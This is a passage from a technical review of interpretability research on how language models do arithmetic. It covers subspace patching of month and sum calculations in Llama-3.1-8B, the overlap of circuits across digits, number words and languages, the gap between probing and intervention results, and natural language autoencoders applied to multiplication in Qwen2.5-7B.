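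where R is a matrix with k columns, each a direction of length one at right angles to the others. Rᵀh gives a state's coordinates along these directions. The patch therefore replaces k coordinates and leaves the other 4,096 − k dimensions of the state unchanged.

The search starts with a hypothesis about the steps of the calculation and uses it to predict the answer after each patch. Suppose the source is "six months after October" and the base is "two months after April". Moving only the starting month should give two months after October, which is December. Moving only the offset should give six months after April, which is October. Moving the result should give the source's own answer, April. The search keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the predicted answer as likely as possible.

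The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues ran a separate search for each quantity and task at the last token, before and after the MLP of every layer. Each search used 3,584 pairs for training and 512 for testing. The best subspaces at layer 18, with 8 to 16 dimensions, gave these accuracies:

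| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. This is good evidence that the MLP combines the inputs, because they stop being separately editable just as the result becomes editable.

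The evidence is weaker for plain sums, because the search could isolate each operand only about 62% to 64% of the time even before the MLP. Feucht and colleagues describe these operands as more "fused". The model may have started to combine them earlier, or it may store both along overlapping directions. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the MLP erased an input, because the later layers may no longer use it.

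### Moving a sum into a calendar question

If both tasks use the same addition, a result from one should work in the other. Feucht and colleagues joined the result subspaces of the two tasks and patched across them. Copying the result from "6+8=" into any month question should give February, because 14 is two more than 12. At layer 18, the patched model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar tasks. For months, it was about as accurate as the unpatched model is on sums of the same size.

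The reverse patch is more informative. Copying from "six months after August" into a plain sum tended to make the model output 14, and never made it more likely to name a month. The patched model also gave different outputs for sums that lead to the same month. For March, it output 3 when the original sum was 3, and 15 when the sum was 15.

The researchers repeated this patch with month questions that the model had answered incorrectly. The correct intermediate sum (30 for "twenty months after October") appeared in the output in 63% of these patches. So in many of these failures, the model had added correctly but converted the sum to the wrong month, an error that can't be distinguished from a failed addition by looking only at the answer.

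The patch also raised the probability of the expected sum plus 100, so 114 became more likely along with 14 and sometimes overtook it. Nobody has fully explained this side effect, but Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified in calendar questions because those sums are always small. The tie between 14 and 114 in the table of circles fits this suggestion. The suggestion doesn't explain how the model distinguishes 14 from 114 in ordinary sums, where it must have some other information about size.

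Weekdays fit the account less well. Patching from weekday questions into sums gave results 4 too large, as if Monday were 5. In a later steering experiment, the most consistent results came from treating Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results and acknowledge they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

### Finding and testing the 28 neurons

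Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two readings of the state, so its contribution to the residual stream is

SiLU(g · h) · (u · h) · d

where g and u are its two input vectors, d is its output vector, and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive values almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero.

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 that write into the result subspace. They scored each neuron by how much of its output vector lies inside that subspace,

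ω = ‖Rᵀd‖ / ‖d‖

and kept those above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. A random vector would score about 0.06 in the 16-dimensional subspace for plain sums. The threshold selected 28 neurons for plain sums, about 0.2% of the MLP. It selected 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

The researchers then averaged each neuron's activation over all prompts with the same sum. As the sum increased, each neuron's average rose and fell with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, which divided the neurons into six groups. To check these groups, the researchers trained linear probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine of the sum's angle for each period. Each group's neurons wrote mainly into the plane of the circle with the same period.

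Neurons in a group produce the angle together. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Each of the six neurons with period 5 adds an arrow in the plane of the period-5 circle, and the combined arrow points roughly to the position for 2.

Some neurons use the multiplication in a simple way. In the hours task, one input vector of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, so their product indicates a sum that also leaves a remainder of 1. Under the heuristics account, this neuron would be another partial rule.

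Products of this kind are also what angle addition requires, since

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Kantamneni and Tegmark had suspected that models use this identity. In the hours task, about 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between their two input vectors. But in plain sums, both vectors of every neuron respond to both operands, so it is less clear how the neurons combine the numbers.

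To test whether the model needs these neurons, Feucht and colleagues set them to zero. In a second test, they set all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero and left the rest of the model intact. For offsets of up to one cycle, accuracy was:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 active in this MLP | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
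| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to these tasks. Accuracy on plain sums fell mainly when both operands were large, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods. Accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so the model can get some answers another way.

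Removing only the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, as one would expect if the short periods separate adjacent numbers.

Other wordings gave mixed results. For a question about the month of a birthday, accuracy was 50.8% in the intact model, 51.5% with only the 28 neurons active and 34.1% without them. For a question about the time of a flight, the corresponding figures were 39.5%, 20.3% and 23.0%. For the flight question, keeping only the 28 neurons was no better than removing them, so the model must also depend on other neurons in that layer.

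### How much the circles control

Feucht and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model towards a chosen sum n′. For each period, they set the state's coordinates on the circle to

α · r · (cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T))

where r is the distance from the centre in the original run. The probes had been trained only on plain sums, but on average they steered the calendar answers to the intended month, weekday or hour. This required α = 10, ten times the natural size, and results varied between prompts. Steering worked for most targets in "seven months after January" and largely failed in "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's post about the study, treats the steering as proof that the network uses these circles. A footnote in the same post calls the story incomplete because of the inflated size.

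Yudin (2026), in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, independently reproduced the probes and the steering. Steering worked better with α reduced to 5, reaching the intended month in 79% of cases and the intended weekday in 65%. That is still five times the natural size and far outside normal operation, but the effect does not depend on the most extreme setting.

Yudin also tested whether the model needs the circles by removing the twelve directions that the probes read in layer 18, a sine and a cosine for each of six periods. Accuracy fell only from 66% to 62% on months and from 92% to 86% on sums. In another experiment, with newly trained probes, removing twelve directions in layer 18 lowered weekday accuracy from 69% to about 25%. Yudin doesn't explain why the two results for the same layer differ. When Yudin removed such directions from all of layers 15 to 22, weekday accuracy was still 29%, about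 twice the chance level. The probes evidently don't capture every form in which the model represents the sum.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026), Todd, Haklay and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the earlier one, tried improving the circles instead of removing them. They trained a small set of additional weights in Llama-3.1-8B. The training moved the layer 18 circles for the starting month and the offset closer to their ideal shape, without checking the model's answers. Accuracy on month questions with sums of up to 96 rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the correct answers.

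A follow-up test complicates this apparently strong support for the circles. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most recovered most of the gain. Training on the circles therefore also changed something outside them, and that change accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy.

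### Whether the search could create what it finds

DAS chooses directions because patching them produces the predicted answer. A known problem with subspace patches is that they can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the first unit holds x but has no effect on the output, the second always holds 0, and the third holds x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the input normally reaches it only through the third unit.

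If the base input is 3 and the source input is 7, patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the hidden state from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the correct value for the source. But the third unit, which normally determines the output, still holds 3. The patch changed the output by using the difference in the first unit to activate the second.

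The same paper reports a real case in GPT-2 small, on a task of choosing between two names. Replacing the entire activation of one MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. Yet DAS found a single direction in that MLP that reduced the preference by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the reduction was only 13.5%.

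Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would accept. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated the directions. Geiger is also a senior author of the months study.

The months study is less exposed to this problem because it searched the residual stream rather than inside an MLP. According to the paper that raised the objection, directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, and one such direction in GPT-2 small kept nearly all its effect in the same test.

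*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that can transform the states in any nonlinear way can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such a search reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. High accuracy from such a search is therefore not evidence of how a model works. The proof does not cover searches restricted to linear directions, like the one in the months study.

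A linear search can still overfit its training data. Eight directions in a 4,096-dimensional state involve more than 32,000 adjustable numbers. The researchers drew their month pairs from the roughly 190 questions that the model answered correctly, so most test pairs were new combinations of questions already used in training. The high accuracies in the DAS table are therefore less independent of the training data than the split into training and test pairs suggests.

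The patches between tasks are a stronger answer to the objection. The search on month questions rewarded only the right month, so separating a sum of 3 from a sum of 15 would not have improved its score. The search on plain sums never used a month question. Yet patches between the tasks gave the specific numbers that base-10 addition predicts, which would be unlikely if the directions merely switched on an idle route. The neuron tests add a different kind of support. DAS helped select the neurons, but removing them does not involve a learned subspace.

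Yudin's removals suggest that the model also adds in other ways, which transfer between tasks doesn't rule out. How the model converts 14 to February is still unexplained, and many of its errors arise in that step. All these experiments used one model. In preliminary tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, Yudin found strong circles only for periods 2 and 100, so other models may not use the same set.

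## Digits, words and other languages: whether the same components are used

Llama-3.1-8B adds months and numbers with largely the same neurons in one layer. An ordinary sum can also appear in digits or in words, as in "44+22=" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Language models get sums in digits right far more often than sums in words, which raises the question of whether they use the same components for both.

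Some components serve several ways of writing numbers. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) found attention heads in GPT-2 small that help to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months alike. Removing head 1 in layer 9, which also belongs to the year-comparison circuit, lowered performance by 35% on numerals, 28% on number words and 43% on months. Continuing a sequence doesn't require addition, however. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far for addition and subtraction. It tested whether a model does better on problems written in words when it uses the same neurons as for digits.

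### Finding the numeric circuit

The study covers 13 base models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Its 2,000 problems involve adding and subtracting two or three numbers of two or three digits. Each problem appears in digits, English, Spanish ("cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a") and Italian ("quarantaquattro più ventidue ..."), preceded by one solved example in the same format.

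De Varda and colleagues looked for the important neurons by pairing each problem with a version in which every sign is flipped, such as 44+22 with 44−22. The operands stay the same, so a neuron that only represents 44 or 22 scores close to zero, while one that responds to the sign or the result can score highly.

Attribution patching also needs a measure of the output, usually based on the correct answer. In Italian the models are mostly wrong, so that measure would find neurons that could produce the right answer instead of those behind the answer the model actually gives. De Varda and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers. Let y be its answer to the original prompt x, and y′ its answer to the flipped prompt x′, whether right or wrong. For any run z,

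m(z) = log P(y | z) − log P(y′ | z)

They rescale m the same way as the recovery score for a patch, so the rescaled measure, M, is 0 on the flipped prompt and 1 on the original. If a model answers "fifty-six" to 44+22 and "twenty-two" to 44−22, M measures its preference for fifty-six over twenty-two.

Attribution patching then scores each MLP neuron at the last token by estimating how much copying its activation from the original prompt into the flipped one would raise M. The 1% of neurons with the highest average scores on problems in digits, about 4,600 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, form the model's "numeric circuit". "Circuit" is a loose term here, because the method selects neurons but not the connections between them.

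De Varda and colleagues then compute two quantities. The overlap is the number of neurons in both the numeric circuit and the top 1% for another format, divided by the number in at least one of them. The loading is the sum of a single problem's scores over the neurons in the numeric circuit. Because M runs from 0 to 1, the loading estimates how much of the model's preference one would restore by patching all these neurons together.

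### Overlap and accuracy in 13 models

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness across problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

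Two sets of equal size share about a quarter of their members when their overlap is 0.145, and about an eighth when it is 0.069. Two random sets, each containing 1% of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.005. So the formats share far more of their top neurons than expected by chance, but most of those neurons differ.

Models are more accurate in formats with more overlap, and models with more overlap do better in English and Spanish. With only 13 models, several from the same family, a third factor could explain this, such as more capable models having both higher accuracy and more overlap. Low overlap could also result from failure instead of causing it, since the Italian set comes mostly from problems the model gets wrong.

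Comparing problems within one model avoids the first difficulty. Problems that a model solved in words had a higher average loading than those it failed, in every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers. The correlation was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian.

De Varda and colleagues confirmed with real patches that this result doesn't depend on the gradient approximation. While the model processed "forty-four minus twenty-two equals", they replaced the numeric circuit's activations at the last token with those from "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", then measured how much of the preference for the second prompt's answer returned. The patch restored more of the preference on problems the model solved. This correlation between restoration and accuracy was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant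 in 32. It was much weaker for random neurons drawn in equal numbers from each layer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, they also compared loading with other predictors of whether an answer is right. In English, loading accounted for 11.0% of the variance in correctness, nearly as much as the model's uncertainty about its next token, at 11.9%. Uncertainty was clearly the better predictor in Spanish, where it accounted for 20.4% and loading for 5.3%, and in Italian, where it accounted for 11.1% and loading for 6.0%. Loading matched or beat two probes trained to predict correctness on 2,000 problems written in digits.

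De Varda and colleagues drew new samples for Llama-3.1-8B in which 80% of the answers in each format were correct. The top neurons for each format, not just the numeric one, predicted correctness in every other format, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.53. When the researchers built the numeric circuit only from problems the model got wrong, it no longer predicted correctness on problems written in words. That circuit came from 400 problems, compared with 1,600 for the one built from correct answers, so noise may explain part of the difference.

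### Engaging the circuit is not enough

When the loading is low, accuracy on problems written in words is close to zero. As the loading rises, accuracy improves but the outcome becomes harder to predict. De Varda and colleagues conclude that a model will almost certainly fail if it doesn't engage the numeric circuit, and may still fail for other reasons if it does.

For example, a model might misread "quarantaquattro", or add correctly and then fail to write the result in Italian. The first error would occur partly before the last token and the second partly after it, so measuring only at the last token would miss much of both.

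However, part of the asymmetry arises because the models fail so often. At the median Italian accuracy of 6.8%, predicting failure every time would be right for 93.2% of the problems. A yes-or-no outcome is also most uncertain when both answers are equally likely, so any useful predictor will show more uncertainty as accuracy rises from zero towards one half. The figures support treating low loading as a warning sign, but they don't establish that the numeric circuit is necessary.

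### Repairing a failed sum with neurons from another format

A stronger test is to restore the neurons' activity in a failed run and see whether the answer becomes correct. Naganna and colleagues did this in three Llama models, using plain symbols, word problems and Python code. They looked for the kind of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues had matched to partial rules in plain sums. Every answer was a single token, so these formats are easier to compare than digits and number words. In Llama-3-8B, "66" is one token, whereas "sixty-six" takes several. The model therefore needs the units digit before the first answer token when it writes digits, but can leave it for later when it writes words. This difference alone could lower the overlap that de Varda and colleagues measured.

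Naganna and colleagues studied the last token in Llama-3-8B from layer 16 onwards. They shortlisted 2,000 neurons per layer with gradients, reranked them with exact patches, and took the top neurons common to all three formats. When they kept only these neurons in the late MLPs and replaced the others with averages, addition and subtraction came close to full faithfulness with the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. They used the same lenient measure of faithfulness as Nikankin and colleagues.

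The model's accuracy still depends on the format. Llama-3-8B got 96.9% of multiplications right in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems. Naganna and colleagues collected calculations that the model solved in code or in a word problem but failed in symbols. They then copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations for about the top 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying them for the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

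They conclude that the formats share a circuit and that the model fails only because this circuit is in the wrong state. The repair shows that later layers interpret these neurons in the same way in both formats. But the copied activations come from a run in which the model had already computed the answer, and most of the labelled rules for addition concern the result. The activations may therefore supply the finished answer rather than restart the calculation.

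The experiments also do not cover attention or the earlier layers, where processing probably differs more between formats. Mamidanna and colleagues' reduced model, for instance, could add plain numbers but failed on nearly all word problems and Python programs. The same late neurons could work in all these formats while receiving their inputs by different routes.

### Language circuits and arithmetic circuits

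If digits and words share components, those components might handle text in general rather than arithmetic. With this in mind, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models. One task is to calculate 2*12+3, another is to do the same calculation in words, and a third is to spell the expression out without calculating it. Others test word meaning and grammar, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet".

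Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs. For each task they selected the 2.5% of connections with the highest scores, using a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. To test task B's circuit on task A, they ran a prompt from task A, kept the normal signals only on B's connections, and replaced all other signals with those from a corrupted prompt of task A. Their faithfulness score usually measures a difference between two logits, scaled so that the corrupted prompt gives 0 and the intact model gives 1. These are some of the scores in Llama-3.1-8B:

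| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out | "is" or "are" | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Sums in words | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Spelling out | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| "is" or "are" | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 0.27 |
| Naming a category | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

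The circuits for sums in digits and in words are nearly interchangeable, which is good evidence that the circuit depends more on the calculation than on the notation. Kisako and colleagues also conclude that language and arithmetic use largely separate circuits, but the table only partly supports this. The circuit for naming categories, as in "roses, and other flowers", recovers 0.34 on sums in digits, more than half of what the arithmetic circuit recovers. The separation is clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where the category circuit recovers 0.09 and the arithmetic circuit 0.41.

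A score of 1.60 means that the circuit favours the right verb more strongly than the intact model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that weaken this preference. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes this weakness of the measure.

Scoring only the first answer token causes another problem. One task asks which part of 6+2*5 to calculate first. In Llama-3.1-8B, the "is" or "are" circuit scored 0.40 on this task, close to the 0.43 scored by the circuit for sums in digits. When Kisako and colleagues rescored the task in Qwen3-8B on the whole answer, "2*5", instead of "2", the grammar and word-meaning circuits scored lower.

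*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper separation among single neurons. It compared the top 0.1% of neurons for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. On average, these neurons overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain, such as language or formal reasoning, and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disrupting one task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The neurons behind the choice of an answer are thus fairly specific to the domain. Some of the larger connections that Kisako and colleagues studied are not, but a connection between two whole MLPs can carry different information in different tasks.

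### What an overlap figure depends on

Which components can appear in a circuit depends on how the two prompts differ. De Varda and colleagues flip the sign, Han and colleagues mostly change one operand, as in 132−129 and 130−129, and Kisako and colleagues replace the whole expression. A neuron that responds only to "plus" or "más" would score highly when the sign is flipped but hardly at all when only an operand changes.

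Such neurons may well exist, because models can represent the operation separately from the numbers. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) reports that patching the last token's state from a problem stated in letters into a problem with numbers changed the operation the model carried out, most strongly around layer 15. Some of the overlap between digits and words might therefore come from recognising the operation rather than from adding.

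The threshold is also arbitrary. Naganna and colleagues found the greatest overlap between their three formats with 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and overlap fell as they included more neurons. Han and colleagues varied their threshold from 0.05% to 5% and found the same pattern throughout. Comparisons between pairs of tasks are therefore more reliable than any single value, such as 0.145.

Circuits can differ even when the task stays the same. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeatedly extracted circuits for a copying task from five small Pythia models. Circuits from the same kind of input had average overlaps of 0.39 to 0.80, depending on the model, yet they largely worked on one another's inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found an average overlap of 0.561 when they resampled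 the prompts, and suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Both studies compare connections, and averages over 2,000 problems may be more stable. But de Varda and colleagues don't report how much the numeric circuit overlaps with one extracted from new numeric problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between 0.145 and 1 reflects the change of format.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether one circuit can perform another's task. In GPT-2 small, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports an overlap of 0.58 between the components for naming a category and those for naming a capital's country. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

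Finally, two formats can use the same neurons in different procedures. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify the computation. Naganna and colleagues came closer by assigning rule labels to the shared neurons separately in each format. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the labelled addition neurons received exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, compared with about 5% when they shuffled the labels. For the other three operations, the figure was between 20% and 25%. Most of the remaining neurons kept some of their labels and changed others, as expected if a neuron responds to several patterns and each format brings out a different mix.

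## When reading and intervening disagree: base digits in a small model, products in Qwen 2.5 7B

Researchers look for a model's intermediate steps to identify the procedure it follows. Reading the model's states and changing them often lead to conflicting conclusions. In a small transformer that finds digits in other number bases, the textbook steps can be read at a position that doesn't pass them on. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, five methods gave different indications of when the model has worked out a product.

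The conflict is older than large language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes on these networks still distinguished past from present in 78% to 83% of new sentences, about as often as probes on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When networks started with random word vectors, the probes scored 60% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

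### A digit in another base

Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers can write down the intermediate steps in advance. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained 10-layer transformers from scratch to find one digit of a number N in base B. D is the digit's position, counted from 0 at the right, and the answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B gives the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the power B^D is 16. The quotient is 255/16, or about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15. This is correct, since 255 = 15 × 16 + 15.

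Darade and Thorat used numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They trained three models from different random starting weights. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on number and base pairs that were not in the training data.

The example prompt is "N255B16D1O", with one token per character. The model writes the answer, 15, as two digits. It predicts the "1" at "O" and the "5" at the "1" it has just written. These are the output positions. Because of the causal mask, no position before the digit after "D" can depend on D. That digit's position (D's position) is therefore the only one among the prompt's numbers that can contain B^D or the quotient. If the model computes these values before the output positions, it has to do so at D's position.

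Linear probes seemed to find exactly this. R² is the share of a quantity's variation that a probe accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect reading. The last column shows how well the same kind of formula does when it gets only the raw values of N, B and D:

| Quantity | Where it was most readable | R² of the probe | R² from N, B and D alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
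| N / B^D | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in the right order, from early layers at D's position to late layers at the output. But Darade and Thorat also probed the same networks before training, with random weights, and could already read the intermediate steps, in some cases nearly as well as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained reading and a perfect one.

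An untrained network can't do the task, but its random layers still mix the numbers in the prompt into 384 values per position, which a linear probe can combine into a good approximation of a quotient. The probes' test was also fairly easy, because the training and test examples used the same ten or so bases. B^D therefore took only a few dozen different values, and most of those in the test also appeared in the training examples.

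### What the output positions receive

Information about D can reach the output positions only through attention to D's position. When Darade and Thorat blocked this attention in every layer, accuracy fell to 32%, which is the model's accuracy when it guesses D. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect. Blocking it in layers 2 to 9 left accuracy at 91%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. The attention in layer 1, which reads the output of layer 0 at D's position, therefore matters most.

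This timing doesn't show what the output positions read there, because the quotient is already fairly readable in the early layers. To find out, Darade and Thorat patched the route from D's position to the output positions. A position's key affects how much weight an attention head gives it, and its value determines what the head copies from it. In every layer, they replaced the keys and values that the output positions receive from D's position with those from a second prompt, the donor, and left the state at D's position unchanged.

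The donors differed from the original prompt in only one of the three numbers, and always had a different answer. For the running example, whose answer is 15, suitable donors would be:

| Donor | Donor's answer | Output if the route carried the rounded quotient | Original answer kept, all tests | Donor's answer given, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100, B = 16, D = 1 | 06 | 06 | 100% | 0% |
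| N = 255, B = 10, D = 1 | 05 | 09 | 100% | 0% |
| N = 255, B = 16, D = 2 | 00 | 00 | 0% | 99.84% |

The percentages are averages over all test prompts with that kind of donor. The second row has 09 because the output positions would receive the donor's quotient, 25, but still divide it by the original base, 16, and take the remainder.

The result for D was almost guaranteed. When N and B are the same in both prompts, replacing everything that arrives from D's position gives the output positions the same information they had in the donor's run. The evidence against the staged algorithm comes from the other two rows. If the route carried the quotient, changing N to 100 would have changed the answer. If it carried only B^D, which doesn't depend on N, changing B to 10 would have changed the power from 16 to 10 and the rounded quotient from 15 to 25. Neither change had any effect, so the output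 positions take D from this route and nothing that depends on N or B.

The model may still follow the textbook steps at the output positions, working out the power, the quotient and the remainder there. Darade and Thorat did not analyse the calculation at those positions. Any useful step that depends on D must happen there, because of the causal mask and because the route from D's position is known to carry only D.

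The patching results would also fit a model that works out both base-16 digits of 255 at the end of "16", since N comes before B, and later uses D to choose between them. Darade and Thorat's search for a sparse circuit counts against this. They kept about 20% of the attention links between positions, one layer at a time, and blocked the rest. The reduced models still answered 93.4% of test prompts correctly. In these circuits, information about N, B and D reaches the output positions by mostly separate routes, and 17 of the 18 connections found appeared in all three models. However, the reduced models lose about six percentage points of accuracy, so the blocked links contribute to some answers.

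If the model doesn't use the quotient at D's position, it may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the layers that combine N, B and D at the output positions also run at D's position, where they can produce similar quantities that the model doesn't use.

The training procedure may also have discouraged the staged route. Darade and Thorat shuffled the three parts of the prompt into all six orders during training, and both N and B come before D in only two of them. In the other four, D's position cannot contain the quotient, so a model that relied on the quotient being there would need a second method. Passing on D alone works in every order. A model trained with one fixed order might behave differently.

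Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar disagreement in two-layer models that close nested brackets. A probe could read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information from the residual stream had little effect. Blocking attention to the one bracket that had to be closed next lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. But further interventions suggested that the nesting information helps to direct this attention. Removing a quantity at one site can therefore fail to show that the model uses it elsewhere.

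### Turning a state into text and back

A probe can only look for a quantity that the researcher has thought of. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method without this restriction. It uses two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives a single internal state in place of a word's input vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R receives only the description and has to produce the original state. Training reduces the average of

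‖h − R(V(h))‖²

over many states h. The usual score is the variance explained,

1 − average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average state. A score of 0 means that the reconstructions are no better than always giving the average, and 1 means that they are perfect.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each state. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions from which the reconstructor could recover the state.

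In one test, a rigged tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the result 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 anyway. The method's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem.

But a good reconstruction doesn't make every statement in the description true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares vectors, not claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues for checking each claim separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model had read, and that these were about as common at the end of training as at the start. They also warn that the verbaliser might infer more than the state contains.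 This is a particular problem in arithmetic, because a verbaliser that finds 7 and 24 in a state can multiply them itself.

### Five readings of one product

Shortly after the method appeared, an informal experiment applied it to multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B, using a public verbaliser that reads the state after layer 20 of 28. The verbaliser's Hugging Face model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, lists a variance explained of 0.752 on its training data, a mixture of chats and web text.

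Qwen gives each digit its own token, so it answers "7 multiplied by 24" in three passes, predicting 1, 6 and 8. The experimenter took the state behind each digit and had the verbaliser describe it. The descriptions contained other multiplication problems: 9×12=108 for the 1, 2×8=16 for the 6, and 12×14=168 for the 8. Each of these results has the required digit in the required place. Across the products tested, this was true in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the experimenter shuffled the pairings. (The results given for the substitute problems were mostly wrong, although these three are correct.)

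The descriptions suggest that Qwen represents the digit by layer 20 and computes it from an easier product. The experimenter tested this further with the logit lens, edited descriptions and, later, a linear probe. A researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team replied with patching experiments on the same model.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Verbaliser at layer 20 | The description matches the answer's digit in 90.5% of cases |
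| Linear probe at layer 20 | The probe gives the right digit in 50.8% of cases |
| Edited description at layer 20 | The output changes to the intended digit in about 5% of cases |
| Patching | Very little effect at layer 20, rising over layers 22 to 24 and complete by 24 |
| Logit lens | The digit's probability has barely begun to rise by layer 24 |

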